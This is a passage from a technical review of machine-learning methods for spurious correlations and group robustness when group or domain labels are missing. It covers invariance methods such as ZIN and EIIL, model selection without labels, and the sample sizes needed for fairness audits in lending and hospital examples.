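For a lender, the same numbers could describe a steady job and home ownership as predictors of repayment in groups A and B. Suppose the lender uses only employment, scoring applicants 0.75 if they have a steady job and 0.25 otherwise. If employment is the stable feature, 75% of applicants with a steady job repay in both groups, and the score satisfies sufficiency. If home ownership is the stable feature, 80% of applicants with a steady job repay in one group and 70% in the other, so the score misses sufficiency by 10 points. It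 also misses equalised odds by 10 points, because a steady job is more common among one group's good payers than the other's. The lender's file is identical in both cases. If the lender scored on home ownership instead, these gaps would appear when employment is the stable feature and not when home ownership is.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem of Lin and colleagues extends the example to any pooled distribution that contains spurious features. A different causal process, in which at least one of those spurious features is invariant, always produces the same distribution. The proof reverses the order of the causes. Suppose that shape determines the label, apart from some noise, and the label influences colour. Probability theory also allows us to write the pooled distribution as

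P(colour) × P(label | colour) × P(shape | colour, label).

Read from left to right, this generates the data by drawing a colour, then a label with the right frequency for that colour, then a shape with the right frequency for that colour and label. The data have the same distribution as before, but colour now causes the label, and both cause the shape.

The theorem treats invariant features as the direct causes of the outcome, because their relation to the outcome survives any intervention on the other variables. Its proof constructs a causal process for the pooled data but not the domains, which the two-world example supplies. The theorem rules out only methods that would work for every possible process, so EIIL and heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) can still succeed on data that meet their assumptions. Outside knowledge can also settle whether a feature is a direct cause. For example,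 if somebody coloured the digits after labelling them, colour cannot have caused the labels.

To test what happens when a method's assumption is wrong, Lin and colleagues built a reversed Colored MNIST, in which colour is stable and shape is spurious. The table gives test accuracy in a new domain where the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Domain labels used | Shape stable | Colour stable |
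|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM given only the stable feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

None of the methods tested without domain labels or prior knowledge does well on both the standard and reversed datasets. EIIL's training accuracy was 72.5% on the standard dataset and 74.0% on the reversed one, so training accuracy did not reveal that it had picked the wrong feature.

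### Dividing the data by an auxiliary variable

Many datasets record something besides the features and the outcome, such as when or where somebody took a photograph. If the domains differ in this auxiliary variable Z, the distribution of X, Y and Z together may differ between the two worlds even though that of X and Y does not. ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses Z to construct domains:

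1. A function ρ reads Z and divides each example among K domains, with shares that add up to one.
2. For each domain k, the algorithm compares the loss of the shared classifier w with that of a classifier w_k fitted to that domain alone.
3. It looks for the division that makes the total difference largest, and for features Φ that keep the difference small:

   minimise over Φ and w the maximum over ρ and w₁, …, w_K of { R(w∘Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(w∘Φ) − R_k(w_k∘Φ)] },

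where R is the average loss and R_k is the part of it that belongs to domain k. Unlike EIIL, ZIN cannot assign examples one by one. If Z is the date, everything from the same day goes to the same place.

Suppose Z reveals the domain in the stable-shape world. The lowest achievable log loss is 0.81 bits using shape alone, 0.61 using colour alone and 0.51 using both. Using a separate classifier for each domain doesn't reduce the loss with shape, but reduces it by 0.014 bits with colour and 0.012 with both. These reductions are small, but they make shape alone the best choice once λ is above about 24. In the stable-colour world, the same Z would lead the algorithm to reject shape instead.

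The penalty shrinks when Z is a weaker clue to the domain. If Z places only 75% of examples in the right domain, with mistakes unrelated to the features and label, colour agrees with the label 82.5% of the time in one inferred domain and 87.5% in the other. The penalty on colour then falls to about a quarter of its former size.

### Why both conditions are necessary

Lin and colleagues prove that the ideal version of ZIN selects exactly the invariant features X_v if Z meets two conditions. They write H(Y | ·) for the lowest achievable loss when predicting Y from some information.

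- Preserving condition: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every function ρ. No division based on Z may make the stable features look unstable.
- Distinguishing condition: for each spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed amount. Some division based on Z must expose each spurious feature.

The proof also assumes that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature adds information the others lack, and that adding features cannot cancel the penalty on a spurious one. It applies to choosing columns from a table, and a further result applies to linear mixtures of features. No such guarantee exists for the nonlinear features of an image network.

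If Z violates the preserving condition, ZIN can find a division of the data that penalises the stable features, and it will remove them when λ is large. If Z violates the distinguishing condition, at least one spurious feature never incurs a penalty, and ZIN keeps it because it lowers the loss.

Dividing the data by the outcome violates the preserving condition completely. Every label in a domain is then the same, so a classifier fitted to that domain alone has zero loss without using any features. The penalty therefore equals the model's entire loss, whichever features the model uses, and the ideal method reduces to ERM because its objective is just (1 + λ) times the ordinary loss.

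Giving each example its own weight has the same flaw, because the weights can sort examples by outcome. Lin and colleagues cite EIIL as an example. EIIL avoids the problem on standard Colored MNIST because its frozen reference model relies on colour there, but it does not avoid the problem on the reversed dataset.

The researchers tested the conditions in a simulation on a map, where the spurious relation changed along only one of the two coordinates. They varied the information ZIN could use to form domains.

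| Information used to form domains | Average test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Only the coordinate that matters | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Only the other coordinate | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The features | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The features and the outcome | 71.1% | 58.9% |

The irrelevant coordinate fails the distinguishing condition, and its results match ERM's (56.2% and 16.6%). Using the features and the outcome gives almost exactly EIIL's results (71.0% and 58.7%). The ideal objective would reduce to ERM in this case, but the practical version of ZIN doesn't, because it finds a division while training an ordinary model, then freezes the division and trains again with a gradient penalty like IRM's.

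ZIN with the right coordinate also beat IRM, which reached 73.2% on average and 70.0% at worst with the four true domains. Those domains were two pairs of duplicates, and ZIN learned to merge duplicates in a similar simulation.

### Choosing an auxiliary variable

A suitable variable provides no further information about the outcome once the stable features are known. It therefore can't be a direct cause or effect of the outcome. It must also vary with whatever makes the spurious relations change. Lin and colleagues recommend using every variable that meets these requirements.

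For a lender, the date of application could help ZIN detect that home ownership is an unstable predictor, since its link to repayment may change over time. But if a recession makes people with the same income and debts less likely to repay, the date also carries information about repayment itself. ZIN would then find periods in which income and debts appear unstable too, and might drop them.

The lender cannot test the preserving condition directly, because that requires knowing the stable features. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* proposes a related check, which measures how much information the constructed domain carries about the outcome and subtracts how much it carries about an ERM model's prediction. A result near zero is supposed to mean that the features explain the association between domain and outcome. In the two-world example, however, the outcome and each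 feature are evenly split in every domain, so both quantities are zero in either world, and the check would pass without revealing which feature is stable.

A poor choice of variables for forming domains can lower accuracy on real data. Lin and colleagues tested methods for recognising land cover types from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing. Using location to form domains gave 66.1% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for climate variables, 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. They attribute the weaker result for climate to its direct connection with land cover, which violates the preserving condition.

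Even when time is a valid choice, treating every moment as its own domain leaves one example in each, so differences in loss between domains are mostly noise. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) proves that a penalty on such differences can miss the invariant feature with a probability of at least one in four. ZIN avoids this by learning a few broad periods. When it predicted prices of houses built after 1950 from those of older houses, its mean squared error was 0.334, compared with 0.446 for IRM with decades as domains and 0.476 for ERM.

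The CelebA experiment shows how much information may be necessary. The task was to tell whether a celebrity is smiling, using training data in which most women smile and most men do not. ZIN could form domains from up to seven annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

| Method | Information used to form domains | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
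| ERM | None | 47.6% |
| EIIL | No auxiliary variable | 50.5% |
| ZIN | One annotation | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four annotations | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven annotations | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | Gender | 58.1% |
| IRM | Gender | 75.0% |

Using one annotation did not improve on ERM. Using seven closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and IRM with gender labels, probably because several of them differ between men and women. One of the seven, "high cheekbones", is questionable because smiling raises the cheeks, so it may be partly an effect of the outcome. The experiment also replaced one human annotation with seven others, which reduces labeling work only where those seven already exist.

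In fairness problems, the most informative auxiliary variables will often be proxies for the missing group label. Lin and colleagues advise against using demographic, private or sensitive information as auxiliary variables. Following that advice would leave a lender with less informative variables.

### Assumptions in place of extra information

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023) tried to do without an auxiliary variable. They form domains from input attributes that are independent of the outcome, then apply IRM, and they prove that this works under certain conditions on the data. Neither shape nor colour would qualify as such an attribute in the two-world example, because both predict the label.

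*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) shows a parallel impossibility for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. Each graph in its example has a stable part and a spurious part. The stable part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both domains, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. After pooling, both parts disagree 20% of the time. Swapping which part is stable leaves the pooled data unchanged, so any algorithm must fail in one of the two cases.

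Some methods for graphs create artificial domains by splitting graphs into supposedly stable and spurious parts and recombining them. This can make matters worse if the method mistakes one part for the other. In one calculation, the stable part agreed with the label 75% of the time before recombination and the spurious part 85%. Afterward, the stable part's agreement fell to 50%, no better than chance, while the spurious part's stayed at 85%.

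Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable. "Variation sufficiency" requires each spurious part's relation to the label to differ between at least two training domains. "Variation consistency" requires the same part, stable or spurious, to be more informative about the label in every training domain.

Variation consistency has been said to resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but both worlds in the counterexample satisfy it. In the stable-shape world, the spurious feature, colour, is stronger in both domains, at 80% and 90% against 75% for shape. In the stable-colour world, the stable feature, colour, is stronger in both, at 85% against 80% and 70% for shape. The assumption guarantees that the order of the stable and spurious features is the same in every domain, but not which of them is stronger. An algorithm that receives the same pooled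 data must therefore still give the same answer in both worlds.

The GALA method divides graphs into two sets according to whether an assistant model classifies them correctly, then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the sets. The proof that it works requires this division to separate the variations of the spurious part. The proof also assumes that the size of the stable part is known, and knowing it could help to tell the two parts apart in practice.

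In experiments where the stable part agreed with the label 70% of the time and the spurious part 90%, GALA's accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. GALA also did well when the stable part was stronger. On six datasets about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, it beat ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points. The experiments did not include an exact mirror pair, where the two parts swap roles and the strengths stay the same, which would have tested the claim about the counterexample.

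Statisticians meet the same problem when they separate a mixture into its components. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes how Karl Pearson modelled measurements of crabs in 1894 as a mixture of two normal distributions, which suggested two hidden subpopulations. The components can be separated because each has a bell shape. Binary features have no comparable shape, and the two worlds are different ways to split the same distribution.

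Several pooled files can help if they mix the same hidden components in different proportions, as when hospitals use the same types of scanner but in different numbers. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) gives conditions under which an analyst can recover the components, mainly that the measured variables are independent within each component. It also discusses an alternative condition, irreducibility, which an analyst cannot in general confirm from the unlabelled mixtures.

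### Causal tests that need the label

An analyst who knows the causal structure can work out what to test, even without the missing label. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) ask whether a prediction would stay the same if some attribute Z had been different. For example, a model that infers a film's rating from a review should not change its answer just because the film is a romance. Nobody can observe both versions of the same review, so the researchers derive conditions on ordinary data that any model with this invariance must meet.

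| How the data arise | What invariance implies | Fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the features | Predictions are independent of Z given the outcome | Equalised odds |
| The features cause the outcome, and a hidden common cause links Z to it | Predictions are independent of Z | Demographic parity |
| The features cause the outcome, and selective sampling creates a purely spurious link with Z | Predictions are independent of Z given the outcome | Equalised odds |

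Choosing the wrong row can do harm. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, a model had to predict whether the reviewed product was clothing, regardless of whether the review was positive or negative. The product influences the text, so the first row applies. When the researchers enforced the parity condition instead, the model became more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives.

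All three tests compare predictions across values of Z, so they require Z or a proxy for it. Passing a test is necessary for invariance but not sufficient because, as Veitch and colleagues point out, a model can satisfy the condition on average and still change its prediction for individuals.

In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) examine the first row in detail, using pneumonia as the outcome, chest X-rays as the features and sex as Z. They show that if a model's scores have the same distribution for women and men with the same diagnosis, its average loss stays the same when the link between sex and pneumonia changes but the overall rate of pneumonia does not. For example, a model that misses 20% of pneumonia cases in both women and men misses 20% whatever the mix of patients. But a model that misses 10% in women and 40% in men misses 13% overall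 when women make up 90% of the cases, and 37% when they make up 10%.

They also prove that the best model with this stability satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity whenever pneumonia is more common in one sex. The proofs assume that what pneumonia affects in the image can be separated from what sex affects. That is plausible for these X-rays, but less so for heart recordings, where the same disease looks different in children and adults.

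The experiment used training data in which 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary network performed best on similar test data, but its performance fell quickly as the association between sex and diagnosis weakened or reversed. Makar and D'Amour compared two penalties for preventing this. One compares women and men with the same diagnosis, but a training batch of 64 images contains on average only about two men with pneumonia, so the comparison is very noisy. The other reweights patients until sex and diagnosis are unrelated, giving a man with pneumonia a weight of about 6.6 and a woman with pneumonia about 0.4. The reweighted penalty was more stable and came closer to equalised odds. Both penalties need every training patient's sex, but the finished model can make predictions without it.

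### When domain labels are not enough

Even with complete domain labels, invariance methods can't identify the invariant features if the domains are too few or too similar. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives a simulated example with two features. In the first two domains, one feature alone is invariant and so is the pair, and it takes a third domain to rule out the pair.

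*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires domains to differ enough that the relation between the selected features and the outcome varies across domains whenever a stable feature is left out or a spurious one is added. It also requires that spurious features cannot compensate exactly for a missing stable one. For linear models, *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) weakens the requirement on domain differences by also using differences in prediction error between domains, which can identify the causes in a two-domain case where an earlier condition fails.

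According to *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026), one base domain and two others are enough to recover an entire causal graph. This assumes that the graph has no loops, its mechanisms are the same in every domain, and the observed variables correspond one-to-one with the hidden sources of variation.

How much the domains differ can matter more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference by γ, which is how much the spurious features shift between domains when the stable features are held fixed. In their linear model, no amount of data can identify the stable features if the link between spurious features and outcome is the same in every domain. If the domains vary in every spurious direction, the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data needed.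 In simulations, the method correctly selected 20% of the stable features at γ = 0.1 and 100% at γ = 0.6.

Identification also doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm will find the answer. Zhou and colleagues construct worst cases, with as few as two labelled domains, in which checking every candidate would find the stable features from a moderate amount of data. If an unproved hardness assumption holds, no fast algorithm could do the same. In simulations designed to contain many near-invariant alternatives, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

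Hidden causes can make an invariant model the wrong goal. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated domains that differed in an unrecorded variable affecting both a feature and the outcome. The outcome rose with the feature within each domain, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards. IRM and group DRO gave similarly wrong results even with domain labels. Adding summary statistics for each domain, such as the feature's mean and spread, to an ordinary regression recovered the upward slope. Also adding a recorded proxy for the hidden cause further improved predictions in new domains. A user without domain labels could add such a proxy but could not compute the summary statistics for each domain.

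## How are these methods tuned and checked without labels?

Methods that train without group labels often still use them for tuning, because researchers train many versions and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Just Train Twice adds two settings to the usual ones: how long to train the first model, and how many times to repeat the examples that model got wrong when training the second.

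*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its versions. It compares nine methods on seven datasets under three such rules and finds that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), it also recommends that researchers disclose any result for which they used the test domain to select the model. The 2022 paper suggests that selecting a model without the test domain is hard because held-out data from the training domains contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a model that relies on that correlation scores well.

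### What average accuracy selects

Liu and colleagues, who introduced Just Train Twice, measured how much their method and two others depend on validation labels. They tuned each method once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
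|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods did worse than the study's ERM models, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison favors ERM, because the researchers tuned those models for worst-group accuracy. Still, a user without validation labels cannot expect to match the published figures.

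Tuning for average accuracy typically selected weaker penalties and longer training, which let a network memorise its training set. Just Train Twice is also sensitive to the length of its first stage. On Waterbirds, it worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse outside that range. Users cannot identify this range from average accuracy.

Few labels were enough to find good settings. With 119 pictures, a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 photographs) gave 82.2%, slightly more than the full set. A random twentieth would contain only about nine blond men, the group that matters most for choosing settings. Such a small sample can work because good and bad settings differ by tens of percentage points.

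### Choosing by the worst class

A user without group labels still knows the outcome for each validation example, and so can calculate accuracy for each class. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested rules for when to stop training, including the use of per-class accuracy, in a benchmark of 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. For each model, it compared the worst-group accuracy at the point where a rule would have stopped training with the highest worst-group accuracy at any stopping point. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy was lost under each rule, in percentage points. The averages cover six datasets, including CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

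| Stop when this is highest | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Worst-class accuracy works when the neglected group belongs mostly to a neglected class. On CelebA, for example, blond people are the rarer class and blond men the rarest group, so a model that classifies nearly everyone as not blond has both low worst-class accuracy and low worst-group accuracy.

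The rule can fail when a model does badly on only a small part of a class. Suppose 10% of a lender's good payers belong to group B and the rest to group A, and good payers are the class on which the lender's models do worst. Model 1 approves 90% of the good payers in group A and 30% of those in B. Model 2 approves 82% and 80%. Accuracy for the whole class is 84% for Model 1 and 81.8% for Model 2, so the rule selects Model 1, although it is 50 points worse for B.

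Yang and colleagues also compared complete methods without using group labels in training or validation, choosing every setting by worst-class accuracy. Methods that normally need groups used the classes as groups. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 57.8% for CVaR and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. Resampling the data so that the classes were the same size gave 64.3%.

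On CelebA, Just Train Twice scored 48.3% in this comparison, below ERM's 57.6% and far below the 81.1% reported in the paper that introduced it. Missing validation labels probably explain only part of that last difference. Across the whole benchmark, replacing worst-group with worst-class selection lowered scores by less than 2 points on average, so the two studies must also differ in implementation or in the settings they searched.

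The label-free gains were mostly limited to datasets with a strong spurious correlation or unequal classes. Where a group was rare but not linked to the outcome, the methods hardly improved on ERM. Where a group was absent from training, they did slightly worse. On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision in their worst class, so selecting for worst-group accuracy could mean more false alarms in a diagnostic model.

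### The labels that recent methods use

Recent methods use group labels in training, use them only on validation data, or do not use them at all.

The first tier includes group DRO and SCER. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCER, which averages the network's features for every combination of class and domain. It penalises the classifier for using directions in which the domains differ within a class, and rewards it for using directions in which the classes differ within a domain.

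Methods that use labels for "validation only" use them in very different ways. Just Train Twice uses them to choose settings. So does Correct-n-Contrast, which trains its second model to give similar features to examples of the same class that the first model treated differently. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses the labels for training. It freezes an ERM network and refits the last layer on a validation subset with groups of equal size.

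Three methods in the third tier construct their own groups. GEORGE clusters a network's features, while ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the prediction. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) introduces neural classification trees (NCT), which sort examples by whether the model gets them right. Evidential Alignment (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*) trains the last layer to estimate its own uncertainty instead of constructing groups. It then refits that layer on half the validation data, using the uncertainty to set weights, and selects models by worst-class accuracy on the other half.

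The table gives worst-group accuracy. The figures for SCER and Evidential Alignment come from their own papers, and the rest come from the comparison by Garg and colleagues.

| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Group DRO | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Training | SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Validation only | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Validation only | Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% |
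| Validation only | DFR | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| None | ERM | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| None | GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| None | ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| None | Evidential Alignment | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| None | NCT | 88.0% | 86.1% |

The table suggests that group labels add about 5 points on CelebA and almost nothing on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result is weaker than it looks, because the people who built the dataset used background labels to construct its validation set. In the training data, 95% of land birds appear on land, but the validation set has 467 land birds on land and 466 on water, with 133 water birds on each background.

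Evidential Alignment trains on half of that validation set and draws equally from the two classes, so the four combinations of bird and background appear about equally often in training. DFR needs labels to achieve the same balance. This balance probably matters more than the weights. The formula gives a correctly classified example a weight of 1 and a misclassified one a weight between 0 and 1, although Ye and colleagues say their method upweights mistakes according to their uncertainty. The CelebA result is better evidence for the method, since men make up only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set.

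Comparison tables can also list a result under the wrong level of label access. Ye and colleagues list Learning from Failure as using no validation labels, with 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues got these figures by tuning with group labels, and got 44.1% and 24.4% when they tuned without them. Garg and colleagues list 87.3% on Waterbirds for environment inference (EIIL), but the paper they cite, which introduced the method, reported 78.7%.

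### Validation on groups the method inferred

NCT replaces labelled validation groups with pseudo-groups that it creates. It trains a network for one to three passes. Within each class, it sends the training examples that this network gets right to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch. It then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class, and may split the branches once more.

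Garg and colleagues choose settings and the number of splits by sorting the validation examples into the branches the network predicts for them and taking the lowest accuracy in any branch. This pseudo-worst-group accuracy differs from accuracy in a real group. Each branch belongs to one class, so if the network mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird, the error counts against a land-bird branch.

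Selection depends on whether the two measures rank models in the same order. Garg and colleagues used the true labels to check this throughout training. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on a version of Colored MNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on skin-lesion images. It was only 0.43 on a digit dataset whose hidden group is rare images of the digit 8. ERM already classified most of those images correctly, so mistakes were a poor indicator of group membership. NCT's worst-group accuracy there was 93.7%, no better than ERM's 93.9%.

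Even when the pseudo-group score gives a good ranking, it can be a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. After the first split, the score was 70% on CelebA, while the true worst-group accuracy on test data was 86%. On the digits, the score was 78% and the true accuracy was 94%. The score was too low both times, but without true labels a user wouldn't know the direction or size of the error.

The more basic problem is circular. Like EIIL's domains, the pseudo-groups are useful only if the first network relies on the spurious feature, and here the validation score depends on the same assumption. Garg and colleagues derive how quickly the groups lose their meaning. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and ε the share of predictions that depart from the spurious feature, equally often whether or not it is right. The share of the network's mistakes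 that come from the minority groups is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 72% of the mistakes. With ε = 0.2, the share falls to 17%, and with ε = 0.5 it is 5%, the same as in the whole dataset. A user can't measure ε without labels for the spurious feature. If ε is large, training improves accuracy in the wrong groups, and the improvement looks like a success when validated on those groups.

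A pseudo-group can contain nearly all of the target group and still consist mostly of other people. On CelebA, the pseudo-group that Just Train Twice built from misclassified examples contained 95% of the blond men, but they made up only 9% of it. Raising their accuracy from 40% to 80% would raise the pseudo-group's accuracy by less than 4 points.

Park and colleagues ran SCER on domains inferred by EIIL and reached 72.6% average accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 68.2% for DRO on the same domains, though results varied by 5 to 7 points between runs. The inferred domains matched the true groups more than 95% of the time, which explains why the experiment worked. But the researchers could calculate this match only because they had the true group labels.

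### Two validation images per group

Most benchmarks have enough validation data to measure every group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with far less. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups each made up 1% of both sets, or eight training images and two validation images.

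If a group has only two images, its accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one model classifies 80% of a group correctly and another 60%. If their mistakes are independent, the worse model will do at least as well on the two images 54% of the time. Delzer and Bender selected models by the average of four group accuracies, so one image in a two-image group could move the score by 12.5 points.

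Each method that needs group labels was run once with true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of nine dataset versions. For the simplest one, squares on a dark or bright background, the labels were nearly perfect. For a dataset in which the opacity of a watermark correlated with smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one of the small groups belonged there. SpRAy gave no usable labels for hair colour with gender as the spurious feature, and often clustered those images by background colour.

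Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have found the same groups, so the inferred labels relied partly on knowledge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Inferred labels usually gave worse results than true ones, but not always. On the watermark data, group DRO reached 40.8% worst-group accuracy with inferred labels and only 4.8% with true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mostly to the two-image validation groups, which made the choice of model nearly arbitrary.

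Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which uses no group labels, had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. On one version of the hair-colour data, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41% to 68%. The method alters each image until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the image really changed class. If it didn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It selects a model by how often the teacher agrees with that model, so it needs a reliable teacher. In the experiments, the teacher was a model trained on data with groups of equal size. A user without group labels could not build such a teacher, but a human expert could take its place.

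### How many labels an audit needs

Choosing a model only requires ranking the candidates correctly, but an audit has to estimate the size of a gap, which usually takes many more labels. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its diagnostic model misses a larger share of cases in group B, which makes up 10% of patients. In every group, 20% of patients have the disease. The model detects 80% of cases outside B and 75% in B. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

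Only patients with the disease reveal anything about true-positive rates. A random sample contains nine such patients from outside B for each one in B, so the number needed from B is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + (0.80 × 0.20) / 9] / 0.05² ≈ 644.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The bracket adds the chance variation in B's rate to the much smaller variation in everyone else's rate. Patients who belong to B and have the disease are 10% × 20% = 2% of all patients, so finding 644 of them takes about 32,200 randomly drawn records.

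The hospital can get by with fewer if it uses what it already knows.

| How the hospital draws records | Cases from group B | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all patients | 644 | 32,200 |
| At random from patients with the disease | 644 | 6,440 |
| From patients with the disease, oversampling those a proxy flags | about 1,120 | 3,800 |
| Equal numbers of patients with the disease from each group | 1,090 | 2,180 |

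The second design needs 80% fewer labels and loses no information about true-positive rates. It requires knowing the true outcome before sampling, which is realistic for a hospital with follow-up records, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The third design assumes a proxy that flags 18% of the patients with the disease. Half of the flagged patients belong to B, and they make up 90% of B's cases. The hospital labels 2,200 flagged patients and 1,600 others, and weights the results to match the population. It has to include the others because the model may perform differently for members of B whom the proxy misses. Only about 20 of the 1,600 will belong to B, and each will count about six times as much as a flagged member, so a few unusual patients could shift the result.

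The last design requires knowing everyone's group in advance, so it doesn't help when group labels are missing. It is useful when the groups are on file but outcomes are expensive to collect, for instance because a specialist has to re-read each scan. Sampling 5,450 patients from each group would then require 10,900 records instead of 32,200 random ones.

All these numbers are for completed labels from a representative sample. If patients answered a question about their group at the 6% rate seen at LinkedIn, getting 6,440 answers would take about 107,000 requests. The answers could still be misleading if patients' willingness to respond depended on how well the model had served them.

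A smaller sample can show whether a gap is very large. With 100 cases from B, which takes about 5,000 random records, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. Intersections of groups are harder to check because they are smaller. If B were 1% of patients instead of 10%, detecting a 5-point gap would take nearly 300,000 random records.

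Failing to detect a gap also does not show that the groups are equal. To show that they are nearly equal, the hospital could require the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap to lie within 5 percentage points of zero. If the true rates were both 80%, it would need about 750 cases from B, or 37,000 random records, for an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

The hospital should not audit a model on the same labels it used to choose it. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so if a model classifies about 80% of them correctly, that accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 3 points. If 16 versions were equally accurate and their sampling errors independent, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 5 points above its true accuracy, which is as large as the gap the hospital is trying to detect.

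## What changes when labels are missing at prediction time or the domain is new?

After a model passes an audit, it is used on people outside the audit sample, and group labels have three uses at this stage. A lender may need each applicant's label to decide the case, or labels for a sample of applicants in a new city to adapt the model to that city. The lender also needs labels for occasional samples to check whether a gap between groups has opened.

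### A separate threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* shows how to choose the group-specific cut-offs mentioned earlier. The lender learns them from past data on scores, outcomes and groups, and then needs each new applicant's score and group to apply them.

One cut-off per group is usually enough for demographic parity or equal opportunity. Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because each cut-off fixes the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate together. Suppose a cut-off for group A approves 80% of good payers and 20% of defaulters, while the best one for group B approves 60% and 20%. No single cut-off gives A the same pair of rates as B. The lender can match them by randomly choosing a third of A's applicants, ignoring their scores, and approving one in five of them at random. A's true-positive rate becomes ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%, and its false-positive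 rate stays at 20%.

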